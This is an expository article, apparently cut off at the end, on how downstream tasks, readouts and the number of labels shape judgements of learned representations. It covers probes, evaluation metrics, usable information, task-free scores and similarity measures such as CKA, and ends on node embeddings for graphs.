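# How the downstream task shapes judgements of learned representations, from graph embeddings to language model probes

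## Learned representations and how they are scored

A machine learning model turns each input, such as a word, an image or a network, into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes with that. The vector a trained model produces for an input, or for part of one, is called a representation. Its numbers are a by-product of training for some other objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, so a single coordinate usually means nothing to a human reader. Researchers mostly judge a representation by trying it on a downstream task, which is a task it was not necessarily trained for. The procedure that turns the vectors into an answer is called the readout. The resulting score depends on the vectors, the readout and the task together, and much of the trouble in this field comes from attributing it to the vectors alone.

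### From input to vector

The simplest learned representations are lookup tables. A word embedding assigns one fixed vector to each word in a vocabulary, regardless of the sentence the word appears in. *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) compared six ways of building such tables, each with 50 numbers per word. A node embedding likewise assigns a vector to each node in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (Jin, Heimann and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a mapping that should give similar nodes similar vectors. Similar nodes may be close together in the network, or they may play the same role in it, like two distant hubs, and most methods favour one kind of similarity over the other.

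A language model does more than look things up. Nearly all current ones are transformers, whose workings Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out step by step. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token picks out one row of a matrix as its starting vector. Every layer then adds two updates to every vector. An attention block brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and a feedforward block transforms what has gathered at the position itself. Writing x(i, l) for the vector at token position i after layer l:

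x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + attention update + feedforward update

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

Each of these intermediate vectors, called an activation or hidden state, belongs to one layer and one token position. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) read activations from 31 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which would give 12,400 vectors for a 400-token passage.

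An embedding is a representation that someone has taken out of a model for use elsewhere, with one vector per item, such as a word, document or node. A search engine that stores a vector for each document holds embeddings. Ferrando and colleagues use "representation" and "activation" interchangeably, and the choice of word often makes no difference. The distinction between embedding and activation matters when someone asks what the model itself does with the information, because later layers may still act on an activation, whereas an embedding is used outside the model.

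A pooling rule reduces a text's token vectors to a single vector. Mean pooling averages the token vectors, and max pooling keeps the largest value in each coordinate. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, because in a model where attention runs only backwards, the last token is the only one with access to the whole text. Hazenoot and colleagues note that averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, while taking the maximum is more sensitive to outliers.

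The choice of pooling rule can greatly affect the score. For a document-retrieval model built on Google's Gemma 3, *M3DR* (2025) reports 49.31 with last-token pooling and 35.85 with mean pooling, on a scale that rewards relevant pages near the top of the first five results. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025), which describes a text embedding model from the same family, reports that mean pooling did best. EmbeddingGemma is an encoder, in which every token has access to the full text, but this difference in architecture cannot be the whole explanation. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on three models with backward-only attention, measuring how well a linear readout could detect 17 concepts in passages of text. Mean pooling was among the better rules, and last-token pooling lagged. The average gap between the best rule and last-token pooling was small (0.7799 against 0.7640, where 0.5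 is chance), but it grew to between 0.042 and 0.113 on concepts of middling difficulty.

Most of these comparisons freeze the model, keeping its parameters fixed while the readout learns. Fine-tuning instead trains the model on the downstream task as well. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) argues that this makes it unclear whether a good result is due to the original representation or the extra training. Freezing the model removes that ambiguity, but the results are less informative about how well the model would perform after fine-tuning.

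### Reading the vectors

There are two kinds of readout. Trained readouts learn from labelled examples, and the standard choice is logistic regression. It takes a vector h, computes a weighted sum w·h + b, and converts the result into a probability. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) applies this method to the last token of a sentence to predict whether the sentence is grammatical. A linear readout like this, trained on frozen activations to predict a labelled property, is called a linear probe.

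A small neural network can replace the linear formula and draw curved boundaries between classes, but this flexibility does not always improve the score. When Agarwal compared a two-layer network with the linear probe, the network scored 0.008 to 0.18 lower on the five hardest grammatical and lexical concepts. Both probes were close to chance on those concepts, and the network overfitted.

Researchers who train a readout also have to choose how to use the model's layers. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of what language models retain from their training data, fits a separate logistic regression at every layer and keeps whichever layer does best on a development set. Hazenoot and colleagues instead feed the scores from all layers into a second classifier. The number of labels also affects accuracy. In their experiment on sentences about corporate governance, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was right 79.5 percent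 of the time after training on 100 labelled sentences and 87.6 percent after 1,000. Asking the same model a yes-or-no question gave 82.0 percent, which is better than the probe trained on 100 sentences but worse than the one trained on 1,000.

Untrained readouts fit no parameters and use the geometry of the vectors as it stands. The dot product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. The two measures can rank candidates differently. For a query (1, 1) and two candidates, (3, 0) and (1, 1), the dot products are 3 and 2, so the first candidate ranks higher. The cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, so the second candidate, which is identical to the query, ranks higher.

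The nearest-neighbour readout labels a new item by a vote among the k closest labelled items. It learns nothing from the labels in advance, but it still needs tuning. In tests on satellite images, *Less Is More* (2026) selected the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the form of the image embedding separately for each dataset. The nearest-neighbour results there largely agreed with linear probing. Such agreement is reassuring when it occurs, but Jin and colleagues found that replacing cosine similarity with ordinary distance changed which node embedding method performed best.

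### Tasks and scores

Five downstream tasks recur in the literature. Node classification means predicting a label for each node of a graph, such as the professional role of each person in an email network. Link prediction means predicting which pairs of nodes are, or should be, connected. Retrieval means ranking items by their relevance to a query. Clustering means grouping items without using labels, and the evaluator then compares the groups with known categories. Semantic similarity means scoring how close two words or texts are in meaning, and the evaluator then compares the scores with human ratings.

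For yes-or-no questions, many papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a readout gives two positive examples scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative examples scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four positive-negative pairs are in the right order, since 0.9 is above both negative scores and 0.4 is above only 0.2, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

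Unlike AUROC, F1 needs a cut-off between yes and no. It is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision P (the share of items flagged positive that really are) and recall R (the share of real positives that the readout flagged). With a cut-off of 0.5, the readout above flags the items at 0.9 and 0.6. Only one of these is a real positive, and the readout misses one of the two real positives, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 raises precision to 2/3, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.8, even though the vectors and the ranking stay the same.

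The choice of cut-off can change F1 much more than accuracy. For one of their methods, a set of concept directions in the model Qwen-3-8B, Hazenoot and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.407 on the governance sentences with a cut-off fixed in advance, and 0.659 with the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on the test data. Accuracy rose only from 0.802 to 0.828. Which of two systems scores better can also depend on the metric. On the same topic, a linear probe on Qwen-3-14B was more accurate than logistic regression on vectors from a dedicated embedding model (0.863 against 0.836), but its AUROC was slightly lower (0.910 against 0.918). The AUROC gap is well within the margin of error, so it seems that only accuracy separated the two.

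Evaluators often score ranking tasks by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of one divided by the position of the first correct item. If the first correct items for three queries are at positions 1, 2 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.58. Moving the first correct item from second place to first adds far more than moving it from tenth to ninth, so the metric suits search engines better than tasks where someone will read the whole list.

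### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Extrinsic evaluation measures how well a representation performs on a task, while intrinsic evaluation looks at properties of the vector space itself, such as whether words that people consider related lie close together. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) traces the term "extrinsic" to Galliers and Sparck Jones (1993) and notes the weakness of this kind of evaluation, which is that the score reflects the quality of both the vectors and the task model on top of them. The distinction is not sharp, because semantic similarity served mostly as an intrinsic test in word embedding research but can also be what a user wants.

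Word similarity tasks were used so often because they were easy to run. In *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) explain that the field lacked standard extrinsic tests and used word similarity instead. Researchers hoped that a good intrinsic score would predict good results on all other tasks.

Scores on intrinsic tests mostly did not predict performance on downstream tasks. Schnabel and colleagues tested six word embedding methods on 14 intrinsic datasets, and CBOW, which learns by predicting a word from its neighbours, did best on 10 of them. CBOW also came first at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. At marking noun phrases in sentences, however, it lost by a small but statistically significant margin of about 0.2 points to C&W, an older method that had done much worse on the intrinsic tests. A simple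 word count, without embeddings, beat all six methods on the film reviews by at least 13 points. Schnabel and colleagues concluded that no single task should serve as a proxy for general quality.

Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo (2016), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance*, trained word vectors that differed only in the context window, the number of neighbouring words used in training. They ranked the vectors on eight word-similarity datasets and three tagging tasks. For six of the eight datasets, the similarity ranking correlated negatively with all three task rankings. They attribute this to wide windows capturing a word's topic, which improves scores on most similarity datasets, while narrow windows capture its grammatical function, which matters for tagging. One dataset, SimLex-999, separates true similarity from mere association, and it predicted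 the tagging results well (correlations of 0.85 to 1.00). The experiment covers a single training method and three similar tasks, so it does not show that SimLex-999 would predict results for other methods or other kinds of task.

Newer proposals have had related problems. *Just Rank* (2022) replaces similarity scores with a ranking test, scored by mean reciprocal rank, because similarity scores tracked downstream results poorly. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) compares several label-free measures for image models with nearest-neighbour accuracy. One of them estimates how many dimensions the vectors occupy. Among self-supervised models, its correlation with accuracy is −0.69 on a dataset of textures and +0.52 on one of satellite images.

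### From word vectors to linear probes

The word embedding results suggested that overall quality was hard to pin down, so some researchers instead asked which particular properties a readout could recover from a vector. Schnabel and colleagues did this almost in passing when they trained a logistic regression to tell frequent words from rare ones. With embeddings from two of the six methods, the classifier was almost always right for frequency cut-offs up to 1,000 occurrences, even though several of the six have separate parameters meant to absorb frequency.

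In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) evaluated embeddings by training linear classifiers on single word vectors to predict part of speech, gender, case, number and tense across seven languages. Köhn compared each result with a baseline that always guessed the most common class, and with an approximate upper limit, since a fixed vector cannot reflect how a word's role changes with context. Köhn kept the classifier linear because a linear classifier of this type gives each class one convex region of the space, so high accuracy implies that the members of a class sit together. The embedding method GloVe, which came second on average in the intrinsic tests of Schnabel and colleagues, came last in Köhn's evaluation.

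The name "probe" comes from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took the activations h at each layer of an image classifier and fitted a multiclass logistic regression, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the image's label. They kept the probes from influencing the model and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. In the 50-layer ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 0.99 on the raw image to 0.31 at the last block, with almost no increases along the way.

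No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that result by saying that a probe measures how easy the information is to use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the photograph. They also found that probes did better on the layers of an untrained network than on the raw input. On handwritten digits, random layers cut the error from 8 percent to 2 percent, so a good probe score does not by itself show that training put the information there.

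Alain and Bengio mentioned that a probe could predict labels other than the model's own, and researchers working on language had already begun to use probes this way. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes how the method spread from word vectors to sentence embeddings and hidden states, with researchers reading a probe's success as a sign that a model had learned grammar or meaning. Belinkov also explains that a probing score depends on the probe, the model, and the data used to train each. Since then, researchers have disputed what such a score can establish about a concept.

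Changing only the test data can change a score substantially. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that GloVe vectors reached 75 percent on one test of word analogies ("man is to woman as king is to what?") and less than 30 percent on a larger one. The vectors and the readout were the same, and the task was nominally the same. It is therefore unclear how much a good score on one task implies about other tasks or about the model that produced the vectors.

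## What it means for a representation to be good

A representation's score depends on its vectors, the readout, the task and the number of labelled examples available for training the readout. Changing any of these can change which representation scores best. A representation is therefore good only relative to a readout, a task and a number of labelled examples, and a claim that one representation is better than another is incomplete unless it specifies all three. People often leave them out because their field has settled on a standard set-up. For image models trained without labels, the usual set-up is a linear probe on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Someone with a different task, or with only thirty labels, may be better off with a model that ranks lower on this test.

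### How many labelled examples

In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) describe the role of labelled data with a single curve, the loss-data curve. For a fixed representation, task and method of training the readout, it plots L(n) against n, the number of labelled training examples. L(n) is the readout's average loss on new examples, averaged again over many random draws of the n training examples. The loss on a single example is −log p, where p is the probability that the readout gave to the correct label, so the loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident mistake.

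Several older measures of quality correspond to points or areas on this curve. Testing with a dataset of fixed size gives the height of the curve at one n. Mutual information, which is Shannon's measure of how much one variable reveals about another, corresponds to the height at infinite n, provided the readout is flexible enough to represent any relationship. Description length adds up the heights along the way:

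MDL(n) = L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n)

The idea comes from data compression. A sender transmits the labels one at a time to a receiver who already has the vectors, and both retrain the readout after each label. A label that the readout predicted confidently takes few bits to send, so the whole message is short when the representation makes the task quick to learn.

Whitney and colleagues object that the size of an evaluation dataset is usually arbitrary. They propose fixing a target loss ε instead, and define two measures:

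SDL(ε) = the sum over all n ≥ 1 of max(0, L(n) − ε)

εSC(ε) = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

Surplus description length (SDL) counts only the loss above the target. The ε sample complexity (εSC) is the number of labelled examples needed to reach the target. A lower value on either measure indicates a better representation.

Suppose representation A has a loss of 0.4 however many examples the readout is trained on, while B has a loss of 0.7 for the first 100 examples and 0.1 afterwards. Anyone who compares losses will prefer A up to 100 examples and B from then on. Anyone who compares description lengths, which add up the losses, will prefer A until 200 examples. After 100 examples the totals are 40 for A and 70 for B, and B then catches up by 0.3 per example, so both totals reach 80 at 200 examples. Between 100 and 200 examples, the two measures therefore favour different representations.

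With a target of ε = 0.2, the comparison no longer depends on the size of the dataset. A never reaches the target, so its surplus is infinite. B reaches it at 101 examples, with a surplus of 100 × 0.5 = 50. But with a target of 0.5, A meets it from the first example and B still needs 101, so A is better. The ranking now depends on ε instead of n. This is still an improvement, because users can often say in advance what error is tolerable, whereas the size of an evaluation dataset tends to depend on what data happened to be available.

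Whitney and colleagues also construct a case in which more data reverses the ranking of two representations. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of positions is odd or even. One representation is a single bit that matches the label, say, 90 percent of the time. A readout using this bit can be 90 percent accurate immediately but can never do better. The other representation is the raw string, which is nearly useless until the readout has seen about d examples. The readout can then find the hidden subset by solving a system of linear equations, and its accuracy jumps to 100 percent.

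Rankings also change on real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a small network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the digits.

| Representation | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
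| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

Of the three representations, the autoencoder's does best with 60 labels and worst with 31,936. None of them is much use at 60 labels, so ranking them at that point would be premature. The last column avoids this problem by giving only a lower bound for any representation that has not yet reached the target.

A second experiment used three layers of the language model ELMo to tag words with their part of speech. With 461 examples, layer 1 had a marginally lower loss than layer 0 (0.74 against 0.75), but layer 0 had the shorter description length (885 against 1,009). With 474,838 examples, layer 1 did better on both measures.

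Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures depend on how one trains the readout. They also accept that the older measures are sometimes the right ones. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss at that size is what matters.

### What the readout can use

The readout can matter even when two versions of a representation contain the same information. For a query q = (1, 1) and two stored items, a = (1, 0.4) and b = (0.2, 1), the nearest neighbour of q by cosine similarity is a, at 0.92 against 0.83 for b. Multiplying the second coordinate of every vector by 10 gives q = (1, 10), a = (1, 4) and b = (0.2, 10), and the nearest neighbour becomes b, at 0.997 against 0.989 for a. If a and b have different labels, the rescaling changes the label that a nearest-neighbour readout predicts for q.

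An unregularised linear classifier can perform just as well after the rescaling, because dividing its weight on the second coordinate by 10 gives exactly the same scores as before. If training adds a squared penalty on the weights, this smaller weight cuts the coordinate's contribution to the penalty to a hundredth, so training will tend to give the coordinate more influence. The rescaling destroyed no information, since dividing the coordinate by 10 undoes it, and whether it does harm depends on the readout.

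Mutual information cannot register such differences, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace that observer with a limited one. They first choose a family V of permitted readouts, such as all linear classifiers. For a representation Z and a label Y, they then compare two quantities:

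H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average loss that any readout in V can reach using Z

H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average loss that any readout in V can reach without Z

The usable information, which they call predictive V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

For a yes-or-no label split evenly between the two answers, the best guess without any input has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the best linear classifier reduces the loss to 0.20, the representation has 0.49 units of linearly usable information about the label. In the puzzle with the hidden subset, the raw string has none if the subset contains two or more positions, because no weighted sum of the bits does better than guessing. If V also includes every odd-or-even rule, the same string has the full 0.69. The representation that performs best with plenty of data therefore does so only with a suitable readout.

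If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, usable information equals the variance that a linear regression explains. In general, computation can create usable information, unlike Shannon information. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an encrypted message and its decrypted text contain the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, but only the decrypted text is useful to a reader who cannot break the code.

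The later layers of an image classifier make information linearly usable, which is why Alain and Bengio found that linear probes do better on them. Whitney and colleagues point out that, by Shannon's measure of information, the raw data is always at least as good as any representation of it, which would make learning representations pointless.

Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is difficult to estimate between high-dimensional variables. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear predictions with bounded weights and inputs, the error in estimating usable information shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples.

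The definition depends only on the best readout in the family, so it leaves out how many labels someone needs to find that readout. If the family is rich enough to include readouts that can undo any encoding, the definition also fails to distinguish between representations that preserve the input, because all of them would do equally well. A powerful readout may also have learned the task on its own, which researchers who probe language models try to rule out with control tasks.

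### Separating the sources of error

A low score can mean that the readout cannot get at the information or that it had too few labels to learn how. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separate these causes for self-supervised image encoders. Such encoders learn without human labels, for example by giving similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph. The decomposition starts from ideal conditions and takes away one advantage at a time:

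1. Use the best encoder that the architecture allows, with the best possible linear probe. Whatever error remains is the approximation error.
2. Replace that encoder with one that self-supervised training would produce from unlimited data. The increase is the usability error.
3. Train the probe on a finite set of labelled examples. The increase is the probe generalisation error.
4. Train the encoder on finite data as well. The increase is the encoder generalisation error.

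The four parts add up to the ordinary test error. Measuring them directly would require training several encoders, which takes a lot of compute, so Dubois and colleagues keep one encoder and vary the images used to train and test the probe. They estimate usability error by taking the probe's error on its own training images and subtracting the training error of a supervised network with the same architecture. For probe generalisation, they test the probe on images used to train the encoder but not the probe.

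Two extreme cases show how usability and probe generalisation differ. If an encoder maps every image to the same vector, the probe performs equally badly on training and new images, so all the error is in usability. If an encoder gives every training image its own coordinate, a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly but learns nothing that applies to new images, so the error is in probe generalisation. Real encoders fall in between, and reducing one error tends to increase the other.

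Dubois and colleagues measured this in 169 encoders. With all of ImageNet's labels, a probe on the encoder SwAV was right 76 percent of the time, against 74 percent for the encoder MSN. With three labels per class, SwAV fell to 37 percent and MSN only to 63 percent. A loss-data curve would show this reversal, and the decomposition adds a reason for it, which is that SwAV's vectors were more usable but probes on them generalised worse. Dubois and colleagues also sorted the encoders into five groups by architecture and training data. In every group, the best model with all the labels was different from the best model with three per class.

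The number of coordinates is one cause of the trade-off. Each added coordinate gives a linear probe more weights, so it can separate more classes but overfits more easily. Dubois and colleagues took vectors of two lengths from one encoder, MUGS, without retraining it. Cutting the length from 1,536 coordinates to 384 lowered accuracy from 77.3 to 77.0 percent when the probe was trained on all labels, but raised it from 49.6 to 57.9 percent with three labels per class. When labels are few, shorter vectors are worth trying before looking for a better encoder.

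A representation can have a large usability error and still contain the information a task needs. Encoders that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image had high usability error because the linear probe made poor use of the information in their representations. Some of these encoders are known to perform very well after fine-tuning.

The decomposition also has weaknesses. Removing the advantages in a different order would divide the error differently. The estimates require the probe's training images to come from the encoder's training set, which excludes the common case of applying an encoder to a new kind of data. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of the 169 encoders themselves, and most of the others differ in several ways at once, so their conclusions about which design choices cause which errors are tentative. All the results concern one task, ImageNet classification.

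### Scores that use no task

Testing on many tasks is slow and requires labels for each, so a score computed from the vectors alone would be very convenient. Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, propose one based on how the vectors spread out in space. The first principal direction of a cloud of vectors is the one along which they vary most, the second is the one with the most remaining variance, and so on. In many trained networks the variance λ along the j-th direction roughly follows a power law:

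λ_j ∝ j^(−α)

When α is 0, all directions have equal variance. When α is 1, the second direction has 1/2 the variance of the first, and the third has 1/3. When α is 2, these fractions fall to 1/4 and 1/9.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that good representations have an α near 1, partly because recordings from the visual cortex of mice and macaques show a value close to 1. They also prove that, for linear readouts trained by gradient descent, the time needed to fit the training data grows with α, while an upper limit on the error for new data rises as α falls, so an intermediate value looks best. In their experiments on object and scene recognition, layers with α closer to 1 generally gave more accurate readouts. Computing α for one dataset took about 3 seconds, compared with 48 seconds for training a linear probe.

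Agrawal and colleagues themselves explain why α cannot be enough. If we shuffle a representation with an ideal α so that each picture gets another picture's vector, the cloud of points and α stay the same, but a linear readout can no longer predict anything about new pictures. The same argument applies to every score that depends only on the shape of the cloud.

They conclude that an α near 1 is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. "Necessary" seems too strong. Stretching the principal directions until they all have the same variance sets α to 0, yet an unregularised linear classifier performs just as well, as it did when the second coordinate grew tenfold. The stretching can affect a classifier that has a weight penalty or that gradient descent has trained for a limited time. Judging a representation by α therefore involves an assumption about the readout as well as the task.

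*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* later tested 260 image models. Among those with α below 1, accuracy tended to fall as α rose, with correlations of −0.54 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories), −0.35 on ImageNet and −0.32 on a set of scenes. If quality peaked at 1, accuracy should have risen. The estimate of α also depends on which part of the variance curve one fits. The two sets of experiments are not directly comparable, because Agrawal and colleagues looked at layers within nine networks and at different settings of particular training methods, while the larger study compared the final layers of many unrelated models. The score may still help with tuning a single training method, which was one of its intended uses.

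In the same study, the choice of readout affected how strongly a supposedly task-free score correlated with accuracy. The score was the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest spread in a set of vectors. On CIFAR-100, its correlation with accuracy was 0.33 with a least-squares classifier, whose calculations the condition number directly affects, and 0.04 with a nearest-neighbour readout. The same change of readout lowered the correlation from 0.37 to 0.04 on the scene dataset, but only from 0.55 to 0.33 on satellite images.

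Other scores did better under certain conditions. RankMe, which estimates how many directions the vectors effectively occupy, correlated only weakly or moderately with accuracy across all models, but the correlation was significant in 23 of 24 comparisons among models with the same type of architecture. The most consistent score was intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many numbers are needed to describe a vector's position within the cloud. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six main datasets, but the correlation ranged from −0.76 for types of flower to −0.18 for scenes. All six datasets involve sorting images into categories, so even the best of these results is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

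Evidence from language models also gives little support for judging representations by their geometry. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that effective rank and related measures may mainly reflect training settings, and advises against using them to select models or predict performance. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) tests geometric scores as measures of text quality and finds that they depend largely on text length. None of the scores agreed with the external measures of text quality after correction for length.

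### Several properties instead of one score

Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, give up on a single number and measure four properties:

- Informativeness is how accurately a probe can predict some factor, such as the average hue of a picture, from the vector.
- Equivariance is how predictably the vector changes when the factor changes. Formally, an encoder E is equivariant to a transformation T of the input if some transformation T′ of the vectors satisfies E(T(x)) = T′(E(x)). One test is whether a probe can work out from the vectors before and after how far the hue shifted.
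- Invariance is how little the vector changes, measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after.
- Disentanglement is how well a probe for one factor keeps working when a different factor changes.

Plachouras and colleagues found that image and speech models with similar downstream performance could differ greatly on the four properties. SimCLR, an image encoder, was the best of the models at revealing brightness but poor at revealing hue and saturation, probably because it was trained to give similar vectors to differently coloured versions of a picture. That training helps a model recognise cars but makes it worse at judging whether a tomato is ripe.

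The framework is broader than a benchmark of tasks, but it still depends on tasks, because someone has to decide which factors matter and informativeness is ordinary probing on those factors. Invariance and informativeness also conflict, since a vector that stays exactly the same when the hue changes contains no information about the hue. Plachouras and colleagues say that whether invariance is desirable depends on the task, and that the right amount of disentanglement varies with the use.

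The choice of readout also affects the result. For a vision transformer trained with labels, a linear probe's error was higher than a small neural network's by 13 points for hue and 36 points for brightness. The invariance score uses cosine similarity, so multiplying one coordinate of the representation by 10 could change the score.

DCI, an older measure of disentanglement, has the same dependence. According to *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), its calculation starts from how important each coordinate is for predicting each labelled factor, and the score is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor. Rotating the vectors can greatly lower that score without changing the accuracy of an unregularised linear probe.

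### The tasks inside a similarity measure

Researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) to judge whether two networks have learned the same thing. CKA compares two sets of vectors for the same inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1. It needs no labels, and its users usually justify it geometrically, because rotating the vectors or scaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA is also an average over tasks.

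Let X be a table with one row for each of M inputs, containing that input's vector in the first network, with each column centred on zero. A task is a list z of M target numbers, one per input. The best linear readout for the task has weights

w = (1/M) G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀz

where the matrix G(X) sets the penalty on the weights. Its predictions are K_X z, with K_X = (1/M) X G(X)⁻¹ Xᵀ. The second network's table Y gives the predictions K_Y z in the same way. Multiplying the two lists of predictions entry by entry and adding up the results gives the agreement on this task, zᵀK_X K_Y z. Now draw the task at random, so that the target numbers all have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. The average agreement is then

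the trace of K_X K_Y

which is the sum of the diagonal entries of that matrix. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, dividing this by the geometric mean of each network's average agreement with itself gives exactly the linear version of CKA. A penalty on the size of the predictions instead gives canonical correlation analysis (CCA), another popular measure. Two measures that seemed to differ in their geometry turn out to differ in how they penalise a readout.

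The averaging can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose there are four photographs, of a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. The first network's vectors have one coordinate for the animal and one for the setting, each either 1 or −1. The second network's vectors have only the animal coordinate. Linear CKA between them is 1/√2, or about 0.71, even though the two readouts agree perfectly when the task is to name the animal and the second network's readout can't tell indoors from outdoors when the task is to name the setting.

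The assumption that the targets are uncorrelated implies that two nearly identical photographs of the same dog are no more likely to have similar labels than photographs of a dog and a lorry. Few tasks of interest satisfy this assumption. Harvey and colleagues derive a more general formula, the trace of K_X K_z K_Y, in which the matrix K_z describes how the targets for different inputs vary together. A researcher who cares only about animals could choose K_z accordingly, which would raise the normalised similarity in the example from 0.71 to 1. They also show how to calculate the tasks on which two networks agree most and least, which would be useful to report alongside any CKA score.

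Their result covers only linear regression, and they leave classifiers for future work. Agreement between two networks also doesn't imply accuracy, since both can be wrong. Some geometric measures are stricter than any average over tasks. The Procrustes distance, for example, measures how far apart two sets of vectors remain after the best possible rotation. If it is small (after suitable normalisation), the average difference between readouts must be small too, but a small average difference doesn't guarantee a small Procrustes distance.

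In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar if they are equally useful for a given task, and representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input. Representational similarity is the special case of functional similarity in which the task is to reconstruct the input. Reconstruction is the most demanding task, so representations that match on it will match on any task that depends only on the input, as long as the permitted readouts can also perform the translation from one representation to the other.

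Two representations can match on a particular task without being similar overall. Almudévar and Ortega made 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers. To compare two layers, they fed one layer's output through a small trained connector into the rest of the other network and measured how much accuracy remained. Layers with almost identical representations could nearly always replace each other, but so could many layers whose representations looked quite different. More flexible connectors always increased the measured representational similarity, so whether two representations count as "the same" depends on how flexible the connector is allowed to be. They conclude that no universal similarity metric exists and that researchers should choose the readout family to suit the application. Their experiments do not include transformers, so it is unclear how closely the numbers would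 carry over to language models.

One kind of task-free comparison does not hide a choice of tasks. If a linear map can produce representation Y from representation X, then every linear readout of Y is also a linear readout of X, and with unlimited labels X is at least as good as Y for every task. In the example with the photographs, the network that records both animal and setting is never worse in this sense. But the guarantee depends on having enough labels. Given just two labelled photographs, a cat indoors and a dog outdoors, a readout of the richer vectors could fit the labels using either the animal or the setting. A readout of the poorer vectors can only use the animal, so it classifies the other two photographs correctly if the labels refer to the animal.

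For most pairs of representations X and Y, no linear map produces either one from the other. Each then does better than the other on some task. X does better when the task is to predict a coordinate of X that no linear function of Y reproduces, and swapping X and Y gives a task on which Y does better. Any single number that ranks the two therefore favours some tasks over others, even if its designers had no particular task in mind.

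Task-free scores still have a modest use. An encoder that gives nearly the same vector to every input will be bad for almost any task, and measuring how many directions the vectors occupy can detect this failure without labels. When two encoders both avoid this failure, the evidence for using a score to choose between them covers only the tasks on which someone has checked the score.

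## Node classification and link prediction on graphs

Researchers often use the same node embeddings for node classification and link prediction, and changing the task can reverse how embeddings rank. Embeddings that suit one task can be useless for the other because the two tasks can depend on different information. For example, finding the managers in a company's email network depends on the pattern of each person's contacts, while predicting who will write to whom depends on who those contacts are.

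### Proximity and structural role

Two managers in different branches may never message each other, yet each writes to a team of subordinates. Each manager is most similar to their own team if similarity means proximity in the network, but the managers are similar to each other if it means structural role, however far apart they are.

The embedding method node2vec captures proximity. It takes random walks through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that turn up close together on the walks. Another method, struc2vec, trains in the same way but walks on a different graph, in which nodes are close if their surroundings have a similar pattern of degrees. (A node's degree is its number of links.)

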